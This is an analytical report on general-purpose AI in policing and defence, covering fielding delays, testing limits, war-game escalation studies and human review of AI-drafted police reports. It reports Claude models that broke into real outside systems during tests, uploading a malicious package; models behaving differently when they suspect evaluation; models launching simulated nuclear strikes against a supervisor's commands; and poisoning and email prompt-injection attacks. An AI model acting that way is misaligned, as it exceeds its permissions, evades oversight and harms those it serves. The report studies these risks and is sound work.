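This record is a good reason to distrust claims that a capability is decades away, but it is weaker evidence about how soon AI could do most of a job. Mathematics scores and company revenues can rise a long way before anyone trusts a model to write an intelligence assessment unchecked. Forecasts built on benchmark trends have sometimes overestimated what models can do at work. The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had models by now completing software tasks that take people months. Naam calculates that it overestimates the length of task models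 can handle in practice by a factor of more than 100.

### The case for longer timelines

The best argument for longer timelines is that police and intelligence work often lacks quick, clear feedback. Developers have made models much better at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and works best where a computer can check them immediately. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that METR's original tasks can also be checked this way, involve no other people or agents, and seldom punish a mistake. An intelligence analyst may wait years to learn whether an assessment was right, or never find out. A detective deals with witnesses who lie, and one bad decision can ruin a prosecution. If progress depends on quick, clear feedback, it could continue rapidly in software while slowing in the work that security agencies care about.

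METR's latest results give this some support. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but were weaker at those that needed judgement. METR's staff asked the models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

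But the same update describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Those ratings are hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, but they suggest that models' judgement is improving too. The argument for longer timelines is therefore stronger on reliability than on ability. It gives an agency good reason to expect years in which models do much of an analyst's work and still need a competent analyst to check it, but it doesn't justify planning as though people will keep doing the work themselves.

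### What slows fielding

An agency can't install the best model on the day it comes out, because security checks come first. In the US Department of Defense, an official must formally accept a system's security risks by granting it an "authority to operate". Police suppliers that handle data from the FBI's criminal-justice databases must meet the bureau's security rules. These checks take time, and suppliers keep releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, so an approval tied to one version can be out of date before most staff have used it. ChatGPT had been public for more than three and a half years when the Department of Defense added it to GenAI.mil, its AI platform.

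Classified networks add another delay because they are cut off from the public internet. The supplier has to run a separate copy of the model in approved data centres, usually with security-cleared staff, and transfer each update onto the isolated network. This is slow but clearly possible, given the reports that Claude was used in the Caracas raid. Analysts who work mainly with secret material may still have an older model at work than on their phones.

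In policing, old records systems are often a bigger obstacle than the AI model's limitations. A force may keep custody records, crime reports and video in separate products that don't exchange data, so an agent can't open all the files it needs to build a timeline. Replacing such systems is slow. Britain's Police National Computer dates from 1974. The Home Office began a programme to replace it in 2016, and in 2021 the National Audit Office found that the programme was about five years late.

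Procurement slows adoption further. The US armed forces start planning a budget about two years before they can spend it, which is longer than most models now in use have existed. The United States has about 18,000 law enforcement agencies, many of them tiny, and each may have to find the money and negotiate its own contract. An agency can move much faster by adding a feature to a product it already has, which helps explain why body-camera companies have such an advantage in selling AI to police.

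A language model can't do police work that requires physical presence, such as restraining a violent man, searching a flat or sitting with a bereaved parent. It can take over paperwork, research and some dispatching, so a force might automate most of its desk work and still need nearly as many officers on the street.

None of these delays is fixed. GenAI.mil spread quickly because the defence secretary wanted it used and most of the tasks were office work. A determined government can field a chatbot in months. It will likely take years to give an agent access to secret intelligence and permission to act on it, unless officials accept more risk because of a war or crisis.

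### How defence institutions are preparing for AGI

Some defence planners have started to treat AGI as a possibility worth preparing for. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of the RAND Corporation, a US think tank with close ties to the military, don't predict when AGI will arrive, but argue that it is plausible enough for governments to plan for despite uncertainty about its timing and form. The five problems are a sudden decisive weapon, a broader shift in the balance of power, non-experts gaining the ability to build weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act with their own agency, and instability between states. They stress that solving one problem can worsen another. For example, a country that rushes to get a decisive weapon first may alarm its rivals and cause a crisis.

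In section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA, Congress required the Department of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026, led by the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI, assess what rival countries are doing, and write a policy for evaluating, adopting and controlling systems more advanced than today's. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027, and its mandate ends on December 31, 2027. On the fastest trend in the table above, the 50% horizon would reach a month of work within weeks of the report's deadline.

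## Can a general-purpose system be tested well enough before it is used?

Before police or armed forces rely on a system, they need assurance, meaning the evidence and procedures that justify relying on it for a given use. Engineers have well-established ways to produce that evidence for narrow AI, and they can often do so for a general-purpose system if the task is limited and someone can recognise a wrong answer. Nobody has a convincing method for open-ended use yet, mainly because nobody can say what a fair sample of the work would look like.

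### How engineers assure a narrow tool

Suppose a police force wants a tool that predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years. The developers take several thousand old cases with known outcomes, train the model on most of them, and set the rest aside. They can then run the trained model on the remaining cases and count how often it wrongly predicts an arrest and how often it misses one.

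The developers can do the same count for any group with enough cases. If the tool wrongly flags 20% of Black men and 10% of white men, they can look for the cause of the gap in the training cases and adjust the training. They can also change the model's features (the facts it takes in) one at a time and record how far the score moves. A tool that relies heavily on postcode may have learned where police patrol most rather than what the force wanted to know.

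Test results for the older tools also carry over from one force to another, as Relins and Birks point out, because each force uses the same tool for the same task. These advantages didn't make the older tools safe. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial face-analysis software misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, against at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. But they were able to find this problem because they could count the software's errors.

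### Accuracy, bias and explanations

Relins and Birks argue that these methods stop working on general-purpose models, first because accuracy is hard to measure. Testers have to define what makes a summary of an investigation fit for use, and the definition changes with the task and the reader. A detective may want every lead, while a custody sergeant needs the medical risks first. Results also transfer badly between tasks. A low rate of invented facts in burglary reports is little evidence of how a model will handle a child-protection referral.

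Adequate testing before use seems possible for some police work. To test a report-drafting tool, a force can have two trained reviewers watch the body-camera video, list the facts the report must contain, and mark what the draft omits, invents or distorts. The reviewers will sometimes disagree, but the force can measure that too, as exam boards do with essays. Intelligence assessments are much harder to test because there may be no recording of what happened to check them against.

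Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Bai and colleagues, in which models that passed the standard tests of explicit bias still associated race with criminality and weapons when the researchers probed them indirectly. These associations affected the models' later decisions. Relins and Birks also cite Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who asked models to judge speakers from short texts. The models were more likely to suggest a criminal conviction for speakers of African American English than for speakers of standard American English, which is worrying for software that writes police reports from transcripts.

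Yet both studies did measure bias in general-purpose models. A police force could use the same method by running 500 transcripts through a drafting tool twice, changing only the suspect's name or dialect, and asking reviewers to rate how threatening he sounds in each draft. It would have to repeat the test for every new version of the model, but it would probably find many of the biases that Relins and Birks worry about.

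A general-purpose model will readily explain anything it writes, but the explanation may be misleading. In a 2023 study cited by Relins and Birks, Turpin and colleagues planted cues in their prompts, for instance by making (A) the right answer to every example question. The models then chose (A) more often and justified it with reasoning that didn't mention the pattern. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found similar rationalisations under realistic conditions. An officer who reads a model's reasons for a risk rating therefore can't tell whether they are the real ones. Testers can partly get round this by ignoring the explanation and changing the input, as Turpin's team did. If deleting a suspect's nationality changes the rating, then nationality affected it, even if the model gave other reasons.

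### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose a force tests a drafting tool on 300 incidents and reviewers find no serious fault in any draft. If the true failure rate is p and failures are independent, the chance of 300 clean drafts is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 0.99%, so the force can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. If it then uses the tool to draft 600,000 documents a year, up to about 6,000 of them could be seriously faulty.

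| Tests, with no failures | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Faulty documents in 600,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 600 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 60 |

One fault among the 300 would raise the limit to 1.57%, or about 9,400 documents. The limit is much higher for small groups. If 30 of the 300 incidents involved an interpreter and none of those 30 drafts had a fault, the result would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5% in such cases.

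The same arithmetic applies to narrow tools, and in both cases it holds only if the tests are a random sample of the work the system will later do. Running more tests doesn't correct for an unrepresentative sample. A tester can get close to a random sample for a licence plate reader by covering different cameras, weather and times of day. Much of an open-ended chatbot's work can't be sampled in advance, because officers will ask about situations nobody foresaw and paste in documents of unknown origin.

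This matters more the more a model's behaviour changes with the situation. Researchers have studied such changes in some detail in simulated international crises.

### Crisis simulations

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had one model at a time play eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. They ran each of five models ten times from each of three starting points. All five escalated at the outset, with sudden jumps that the researchers could not predict. In the scenario with no initial conflict, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and 7% for a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none in that scenario. The researchers call the work a proof of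 concept, and they had no human players for comparison.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 48 teams of national-security experts, 214 people in all, with teams simulated by three GPT models in a war game about a US–China crisis near Taiwan. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and the newer GPT-4o chose 9. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices, so the simulated teams were a poor guide to how particular people would act.

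Those models are long out of date, but later ones have escalated too. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models and saw nuclear strikes launched even against a supervisor's commands.

In the best-known recent experiment, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from about 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games, and 76% reached the level of strategic nuclear threats. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. A side reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases the model had chosen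 a lesser action that was escalated by the simulation's accident rule, which occasionally makes a move more aggressive.

GPT-5.2 shows why this is a problem for testers. In games without a deadline, it lost all four of its matches against other models. Its median peak on Payne's scale, where 1,000 is all-out war, was 175, roughly nuclear posturing. With a deadline, it won six of eight matches and its median peak was 900. Anyone who had tested it only without deadlines would have judged it too timid. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change, and 21 games is a small sample. But *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar effect in a different game. In the ordinary version, 65% of games ended in war. When the models knew that play would stop after ten rounds, every game did, including those played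 by a Claude Sonnet model that had always avoided war in the ordinary version.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at CSIS, a Washington think tank, and the data company Scale AI, is the largest study so far. It put 9,514 multiple-choice prompts to eight models, five times each. In crisis scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nuclear use alone stayed below 2% for every model. On average, threats and use together made up 31% of answers when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

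Payne's 95% and this 2% differ partly because the first is a share of games and the second is a share of answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices, and if each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include at least one. The rest of the difference probably comes from the design, since a side that loses territory turn after turn has reasons to escalate that a single question doesn't provide.

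For assurance, the most useful result in Jensen and colleagues is how often a model's answer changed when the same prompt was repeated. The researchers kept the wording identical and shuffled only the order of the options. A model gave the same answer all five times on just 43% of the crisis prompts. On 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Multiple choice is an artificial format, but *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found large inconsistencies in written advice as well. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so it isn't clear that experts would be more consistent.

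The wording and language of a prompt, and the model's settings, can also change test results. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran Rivera and colleagues' game with a small Mistral model and added fewer than 50 words asking it to think about de-escalation. The average escalation score fell by 57% and nuclear actions disappeared. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, cut the score by up to 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. They tested only one model in one scenario, but *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) also found large framing effects in eight newer models playing out a dispute over Greenland. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) compared nine models across languages. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary,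 some models recommended strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

This should encourage a commander who wants a calmer adviser, but it makes testing harder. If 50 words can more than halve the score, a clean result under one set of instructions is weak evidence of how the model will behave once a unit has written its own.

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that these games should not be read as forecasts of real crises, because they show how models behave, while people still make the decisions. They also find the escalation unsurprising, because models learn from strategic writing that dwells on threats and resolve, and from official statements that exaggerate states' willingness to use nuclear weapons. This explanation is plausible but hard to check. It offers little reassurance to a headquarters that uses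 a model to draft options, because that model will have learned from the same texts.

The models may also diverge further from human choices as a crisis goes on. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students in four training exercises. The models made the same choice as the students 25–54% of the time in the first round and 16–33% in the second. The models chose more severe actions in the second round, although their explanations stressed cooperation and stability throughout.

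### When the model thinks it is only a test

A model may also behave differently depending on whether it treats its surroundings as real. Anthropic's "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that the environment was simulated, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

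The testers clearly made a mistake too, and four incidents are too few to give a failure rate. But unlike the crisis games, these incidents really happened, and military users should expect agents to make the same error. Armed forces train on networks and scenarios designed to look real, so an agent could easily mistake an operation for an exercise. A model that suspects it is being evaluated may also behave more carefully than it will in actual use, which would make the test results unreliable.

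### Attackers choose their own inputs

Testing on a random sample of ordinary work also reveals little about how a system will perform against an adversary, who will look for the rare input that makes it fail. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that commercial models give adversaries more ways to attack a military system. Outsiders can plant malicious text on web pages that developers later use for training. The people who rate a model's answers during training can skew its behaviour, deliberately or through carelessness. After deployment, attackers can craft inputs that bypass the model's safeguards, or use its answers to extract training data. Military buyers normally expect to trace every component to its source, but they can't do that for a model trained on much of the web and on ratings from unidentified workers. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that military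 systems may need to be kept entirely separate from commercial models.

Later work has strengthened the technical part of this argument. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes, up to 13 billion parameters. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and the experiment didn't show that the same number would work for subtler sabotage or in much larger models. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Labs disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker steal a company's internal data by sending an email with instructions that Copilot treated as its user's. No one had to click on the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but any model that reads outside text is open to attacks of this kind.

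In 2024 Khlaaf and colleagues quoted the US Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and advised against operational use. But the Department of Defense has since given its whole staff access to commercial models through GenAI.mil. Running a separate copy on a closed network keeps outsiders from sending it prompts, but it doesn't remove a trigger that the model learned in training. It also doesn't protect an analyst who asks the model to summarise captured documents, since the enemy may have written them to manipulate the model.

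### The case that testing can suffice

The practical reply to Relins and Birks is that a police force only needs to know whether a particular tool does a particular task at least as well as the people who do it now, and that officers' own reports also contain errors.

A police force could run a three-month trial in which officers write their reports as usual while the tool drafts reports on the same incidents, and nobody acts on the drafts. Reviewers compare both with the video without knowing which is which. If officers make a material error in 4% of reports and the tool in 2% (invented figures), about 1,100 reports of each kind would give the force an 80% chance of detecting the difference. After launch, reviewers check a random sample every month, and the force repeats the trial whenever the supplier changes the model. Because the test cases come from live work, they are largely representative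 as long as officers keep using the tool for the same task.

This would be good evidence for a report-drafting tool. It would be weaker evidence about rare but serious errors, because showing that an error occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 documents takes about 30,000 documents without one. An average can also hide shared mistakes, because officers make different errors from one another, while one model may repeat the same error in every force that buys it. Human review of each draft may catch some of these errors, though it has its own weaknesses.

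The method doesn't work for advice in a war or a nuclear crisis, because similar cases don't come up regularly and there is often no agreed right answer. For such uses, Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating every question, shuffling the options and varying the countries involved. They also recommend separately testing any system in production, with its own instructions, documents and tools. Those checks can expose an erratic model, but passing them doesn't show that its advice is good. An armed force can reasonably test whether a model summarises maintenance records accurately, but it can't learn from a few hundred simulated games whether to trust the same model on escalation.

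Relins and Birks want police to pause operational use until there is evidence for each specific task. For a restricted tool whose output can be checked, the obstacle to getting that evidence is mostly the cost and effort of running a trial.

### The Pentagon's test office

In operational testing, ordinary troops use equipment under realistic conditions. The main independent check on this testing in the US armed forces is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 so that the military services would not be the only judges of their own weapons. By law, a major weapons programme can't move to full-rate production until the director has reported on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

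In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46. The Department of Defense estimated the saving at more than $300 million a year, and Hegseth's memo called the functions to be cut redundant or not required by law. A smaller office can still formally meet its legal duties, but it will have fewer people to design trials or question a programme's own results. The cut comes as the department is adopting systems that are unusually hard to test.

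Even at its old size, the office had limited power over general-purpose AI. Its legal hold applies before full-rate production, a stage that a chatbot subscription doesn't have. GenAI.mil spread through the department within months, and a supplier can replace the model behind it at any time. To be useful here, the office would need authority to sample live outputs and to require a new trial after a major update. Police lack even this much oversight. Relins and Birks want an independent body that could block a police use of AI or suspend it when the model changes, and they say no jurisdiction has one in the form they describe.

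## Does human review catch the system's errors?

Human review means that a person checks and approves an AI output before anyone acts on it. Nearly every policy on police or military AI relies on it. Relins and Birks describe it as one of two safeguards that dominate police AI strategy, alongside expert evaluation. One reason for this reliance is that a person is generally expected by law to decide on an arrest or an attack. Another is that a rule requiring an officer to approve every draft can be applied to any task, even if no one knows the system's error rate.

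The rule also suits suppliers such as Axon, which calls its approach "officer-in-the-loop". The ACLU, a US civil liberties group, objects that this leaves officers and their departments to catch the software's mistakes. The evidence suggests that they will catch some, mostly the odd-looking ones, and miss many that read smoothly.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine without enough checking. People may miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it (an omission error), or follow the machine's bad advice when other evidence contradicts it (a commission error).

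*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues, reports the classic experiment. According to Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, eighty students used a simple flight simulator for eight trials of just over eight minutes each. They tracked a moving target with a joystick while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

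The aid gave no alert for six of the events. Students who had the aid caught 59% of these on average, while students without it caught 97%. On six other events, the aid's advice contradicted the instruments, and students followed the advice 65% of the time.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Overestimating the aid therefore doesn't explain their mistakes, and telling officers that AI is fallible probably won't be enough to make them check its output.

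Adding a second reviewer, training reviewers and holding them accountable have had mixed results. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews missed events the system hadn't flagged as often as people working alone. Training on automation bias made people less likely to follow bad advice but no better at noticing what the system had missed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that holding professional pilots accountable for their performance made no significant difference, although pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. This gives reason to doubt that the statement officers sign at the end of a Draft One report will help them catch errors, since it also imposes accountability from outside.

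Automation bias may get worse as the software improves. In Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?*, Eric Atstupenas, general counsel to the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, warns that an officer may check the first few AI-drafted reports closely, but after dozens of accurate ones may no longer read carefully enough to notice an invented fact.

People can still do better with AI than without it. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, although automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining mistakes.

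### What reviewers miss in AI drafts

The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes a project at Carnegie Mellon University that gave experienced officers prewritten reports to correct. The reports contained invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of these errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife when police encountered him. They had no training in editing AI text. They also hadn't been at the incidents, and an officer who had been there might well have remembered that there was no knife.

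Some AI errors are easy to catch, but others look like ordinary sentences in a report. In Utah, a film playing in the background reportedly led a draft to say that an officer had turned into a frog. An error is harder to spot when the false statement is plausible. When the Carnegie Mellon researchers told a model only that a victim had not gone to a medical facility, it wrote that the victim had refused to go. In the Australian test of Draft One that Fradella and White describe, the draft said that a man had previously threatened a woman's life, although she had said on the video that there were no threats. The officer testing the tool caught that error, but he was looking for errors at the time.

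British police have had similar problems. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*, studied ADA, a tool that drafts witness statements from Hertfordshire Constabulary's video interviews with victims of domestic abuse. Its error log included an invented "known history of violence" and a description of clear weather that no witness had given. In one case, an officer wrote that a man had knocked the phone out of the victim's hand during an emergency call, but in ADA's version he took the phone and disconnected the call. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird doubt that an officer under time pressure would check a detail like that.

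Supervisors provide a second check, but they usually weren't at the incident either. Adams et al. asked 92 supervisors, who had been approving reports for an average of nearly 22 years, to rate 80 police reports without knowing which ones involved AI. According to the ACLU, officers had used Draft One for 20 of them. Across 354 ratings, the supervisors did no better than chance at identifying those reports. They rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate, equivalent to a drop from the 50th to the 36th percentile, but approved about 22% of each kind.

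The accuracy result is only moderately strong because its p-value is 0.038, accuracy was one of several qualities the supervisors rated, and they judged how accurate a report seemed rather than counting its errors. The approval result matters more for policy. The supervisors sent back almost four in five reports, but they were no more likely to send back the reports they had rated as less accurate and less complete.

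### Does the tool save time after checking?

Axon's launch announcement for Draft One quoted an officer at a test agency who said that officers were spending 82% less time on reports. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka ABD polisine bela oldu* gives more recent company figures of 600,000 reports and about 300,000 hours saved, or half an hour per report. The figure for hours saved comes from customer surveys. Some police departments also report large savings. According to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, police in Fort Collins, Colorado, found that reports took 8 minutes with Draft One and 23 without it.

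Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, ran the first randomised trial, in Manchester, New Hampshire. They assigned 42 officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, then used the department's records system to measure the time between opening and submitting each of 755 reports. They found no significant difference in this time between the two groups. They also found none when they compared 6,084 reports over a full year, before and after the tool's introduction.

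The trial can't rule out a modest benefit. The analysis least affected by a few extremely long reports gives a 95% range from about 20% faster to 20% slower, but even 20% faster is far from 82%. Fort Collins may have got its better result by using the tool on simpler incidents, or by timing only the narrative.

The trial measured only total time, so it doesn't show whether checking the drafts used up the time saved. That explanation is plausible and appears often in news coverage, including WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*. Adams and colleagues suggest other explanations, including that many officers already start from templates and that much of the work is entering details of people and property, which Draft One doesn't do. Axon's newer product, Form One, is designed for that part. In a seven-month test in Lafayette, Indiana, one officer said that correcting its mistakes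 had turned a 30-second form into a three-minute one. Axon replied that the product was still in early access.

More direct evidence on checking comes from Anchorage, Alaska, where police dropped Draft One after a three-month trial. According to the EFF, the deputy chief said reviewing the drafts had reduced the time savings. In Hertfordshire, Walley and Glasspoole-Bird found that ADA produced drafts quickly but added an expected 18.5 minutes of work per incident, partly because officers had to check for errors. The study tested a first version of ADA and did not use random assignment, and some of the extra time may have gone into more careful interviews.

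Officers' impressions are unreliable. In RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), Ian Adams, who led the Manchester trial, says that about half of the officers who used the tool believed it had saved them time. This is a problem for Axon's survey-based figures, and would also be one for what officers in focus groups say about Truleo, the rival supplier. Arnold Ventures' *A Process and Outcome Evaluation of Automated Body Worn Camera Review Technology* outlines a randomised trial of Truleo's video-review software at three Arizona agencies. The trial includes officers' and supervisors' perceptions, but it also tracks what officers do, such as the stops they make, which is better evidence.

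### Errors left in 10,000 drafts

Suppose a force produces 10,000 AI drafts in a year, 5% of them contain one material error, and officers catch 60% of those errors. Officers would remove 300 of the 500 errors, and the other 200 would end up in signed reports. The 5% is invented, and the 60% comes from the flight simulator because we have no measured rate for officers.

If each check takes five minutes, the force spends 833 hours on checking, or nearly three hours per error caught. Replaying a 20-minute recording in full for each draft would catch more errors, but it would take 3,333 hours, and many officers could write the narrative themselves in the same 20 minutes.

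| Drafts with an error | Share caught | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 300 | 200 |
| 5% | 90% | 450 | 50 |
| 1% | 30% | 30 | 70 |

A better model can be worth having even if it makes officers careless. In the last row, officers catch only half as large a share of the errors, but far fewer remain. Whether 200 errors is acceptable depends on how often officers make material errors when they write without AI. If they do so in 2% of reports, the tool makes no difference to accuracy. If they do so in 1%, the tool doubles the number of faulty reports.

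A supervisor who caught 60% of what the officer missed would reduce the 200 to 80, but only if the two people's mistakes were independent. Results from the simulator crews suggest that such mistakes often aren't independent.

### Safeguards that agencies switched off

Agencies can set Draft One, a program that drafts police reports, to plant errors and require some editing, so that officers read what they sign. In a demonstration for the TV station WXYZ, police in Warren, Michigan, showed a draft with a planted sentence clearing the main suspect because of an alibi involving a time loop. Warren required officers to edit at least 10% of the narrative. The software can also add a header or footer disclosing that AI helped write the report.

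Records obtained by Mother Jones show that six of the seven police departments that responded had turned off the features that required officers to review drafts. The seventh, in South Jordan, Utah, required a minimum number of changes but let officers bypass the requirement. When Axon told Lafayette police in May 2024 that reports would carry a disclosure by default, it added, "You can easily turn this off." Lafayette and Fort Collins turned the disclosure off, while some other departments kept it.

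Seven departments are a small sample, and their settings may have changed since. Turning the features off may also have done less harm than it seems. A time loop only catches officers who don't read the draft at all, and an officer can meet a 10% editing rule by rewording sentences that were already correct. The Federation of American Scientists memo points out that planted errors may not work well if they are unlike the ones AI makes.

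A more useful test would plant plausible errors in the draft, such as the wrong hand or a changed time, and record how many the officer found. The force could then measure its own catch rate instead of guessing. The software would have to remove any planted error the officer missed, since otherwise the test could put a false statement into a sworn report.

### The match that never took place

An AI error got past the whole organisation at West Midlands Police. In October 2025 the force advised Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which deals with safety at sports grounds, about an Aston Villa match against Maccabi Tel Aviv. The force's intelligence report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never happened. The group decided that Maccabi's supporters should not attend.

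The chief constable, Craig Guildford, blamed a Google search before he admitted that the entry came from Copilot. In a review for the home secretary, Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, found several inaccuracies in the force's advice, including the invented match. He concluded that the force had shown confirmation bias by looking for evidence that supported a ban.

Anyone could have checked the match against a fixture list in a minute, but nobody did, perhaps because the error fitted what the force already believed. The case doesn't show that Copilot caused the ban, since the advice had other faults unrelated to AI.

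### Review times in targeting

Military reviewers often have much less time. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that automation bias is a significant problem in military operations, where mistakes can kill bystanders. The most widely cited review time comes from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told them about a system called Lavender, which marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. The investigation reported that the check mainly confirmed that the target was male, although the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. Checking only a target's sex would not catch any man the system had wrongly marked.

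The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its procedures require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the definitions in international law and the army's own directives, but it did not say how long these checks took. The 20-second figure comes from an unnamed source, and outsiders have no records to check either account against.

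A better-documented case dates from March 2003, when a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the British board of inquiry found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Patriot is a narrow system, and so is Lavender, as far as the reports show, so both cases are evidence about human review at speed, not about language models.

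The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps set a goal of making 1,000 good targeting decisions in an hour with a targeting cell of about 20 people, according to a 2024 CSET study of Project Maven. That would give each person about 72 seconds per decision. Many of the decisions would be to reject a target, but nobody could read much of the underlying intelligence in that time.

### Does a real check repeat the work?

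Relins and Birks argue that general-purpose AI weakens human review because it automates the analysis itself. On their view, review of that analysis is a formality unless the reviewer repeats the work. A person who reviews a face match can compare the two faces, but to check a model's assessment of a long case file properly, the reviewer may have to read the file, and then the model has saved no time.

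Human review is much better at catching false claims than omissions. Suppose a model summarises 400 witness statements that would take a detective 40 hours to read. The summary makes 30 claims, each with a link to the passage cited for it. At three minutes per claim, the detective can check them all in an hour and a half and find any that the sources don't support. But if the model left out the one statement that gives the suspect an alibi, no link leads to it. Reading 40 statements at random would take another four hours and have a 10% chance of finding it.

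Source links only help if people open them. The students in the simulator had accurate gauges on the same screen as the aid's bad advice, but still followed the advice about two-thirds of the time. Officers in Hertfordshire asked for a page listing the people, places and times that ADA had picked out, so that they could correct the facts before it drafted anything. A short list is probably easier to check than several paragraphs of fluent prose.

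Another option is for officers to record their own account before they see the draft. Engadget's *ACLU highlights the rise of AI-generated police reports* gives the ACLU's reason, that the AI's version may contaminate an officer's memory. The ACLU would rather police didn't use AI drafts at all, which Ian Adams thinks is unrealistic. In the RTI International discussion, he recommends that officers start with their own notes or dictation, let the model organise them, and then edit every sentence. He argues that writing is a form of thinking, so officers who only review a draft will remember less of the incident when they testify.

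Having officers record their own account before they see the AI draft seems the best way to help them catch errors in police reports, because it gives them something independent to compare with the draft. It also takes time, which weakens the case for buying the tool. A force would need to keep the original account for anyone else to make the comparison later.

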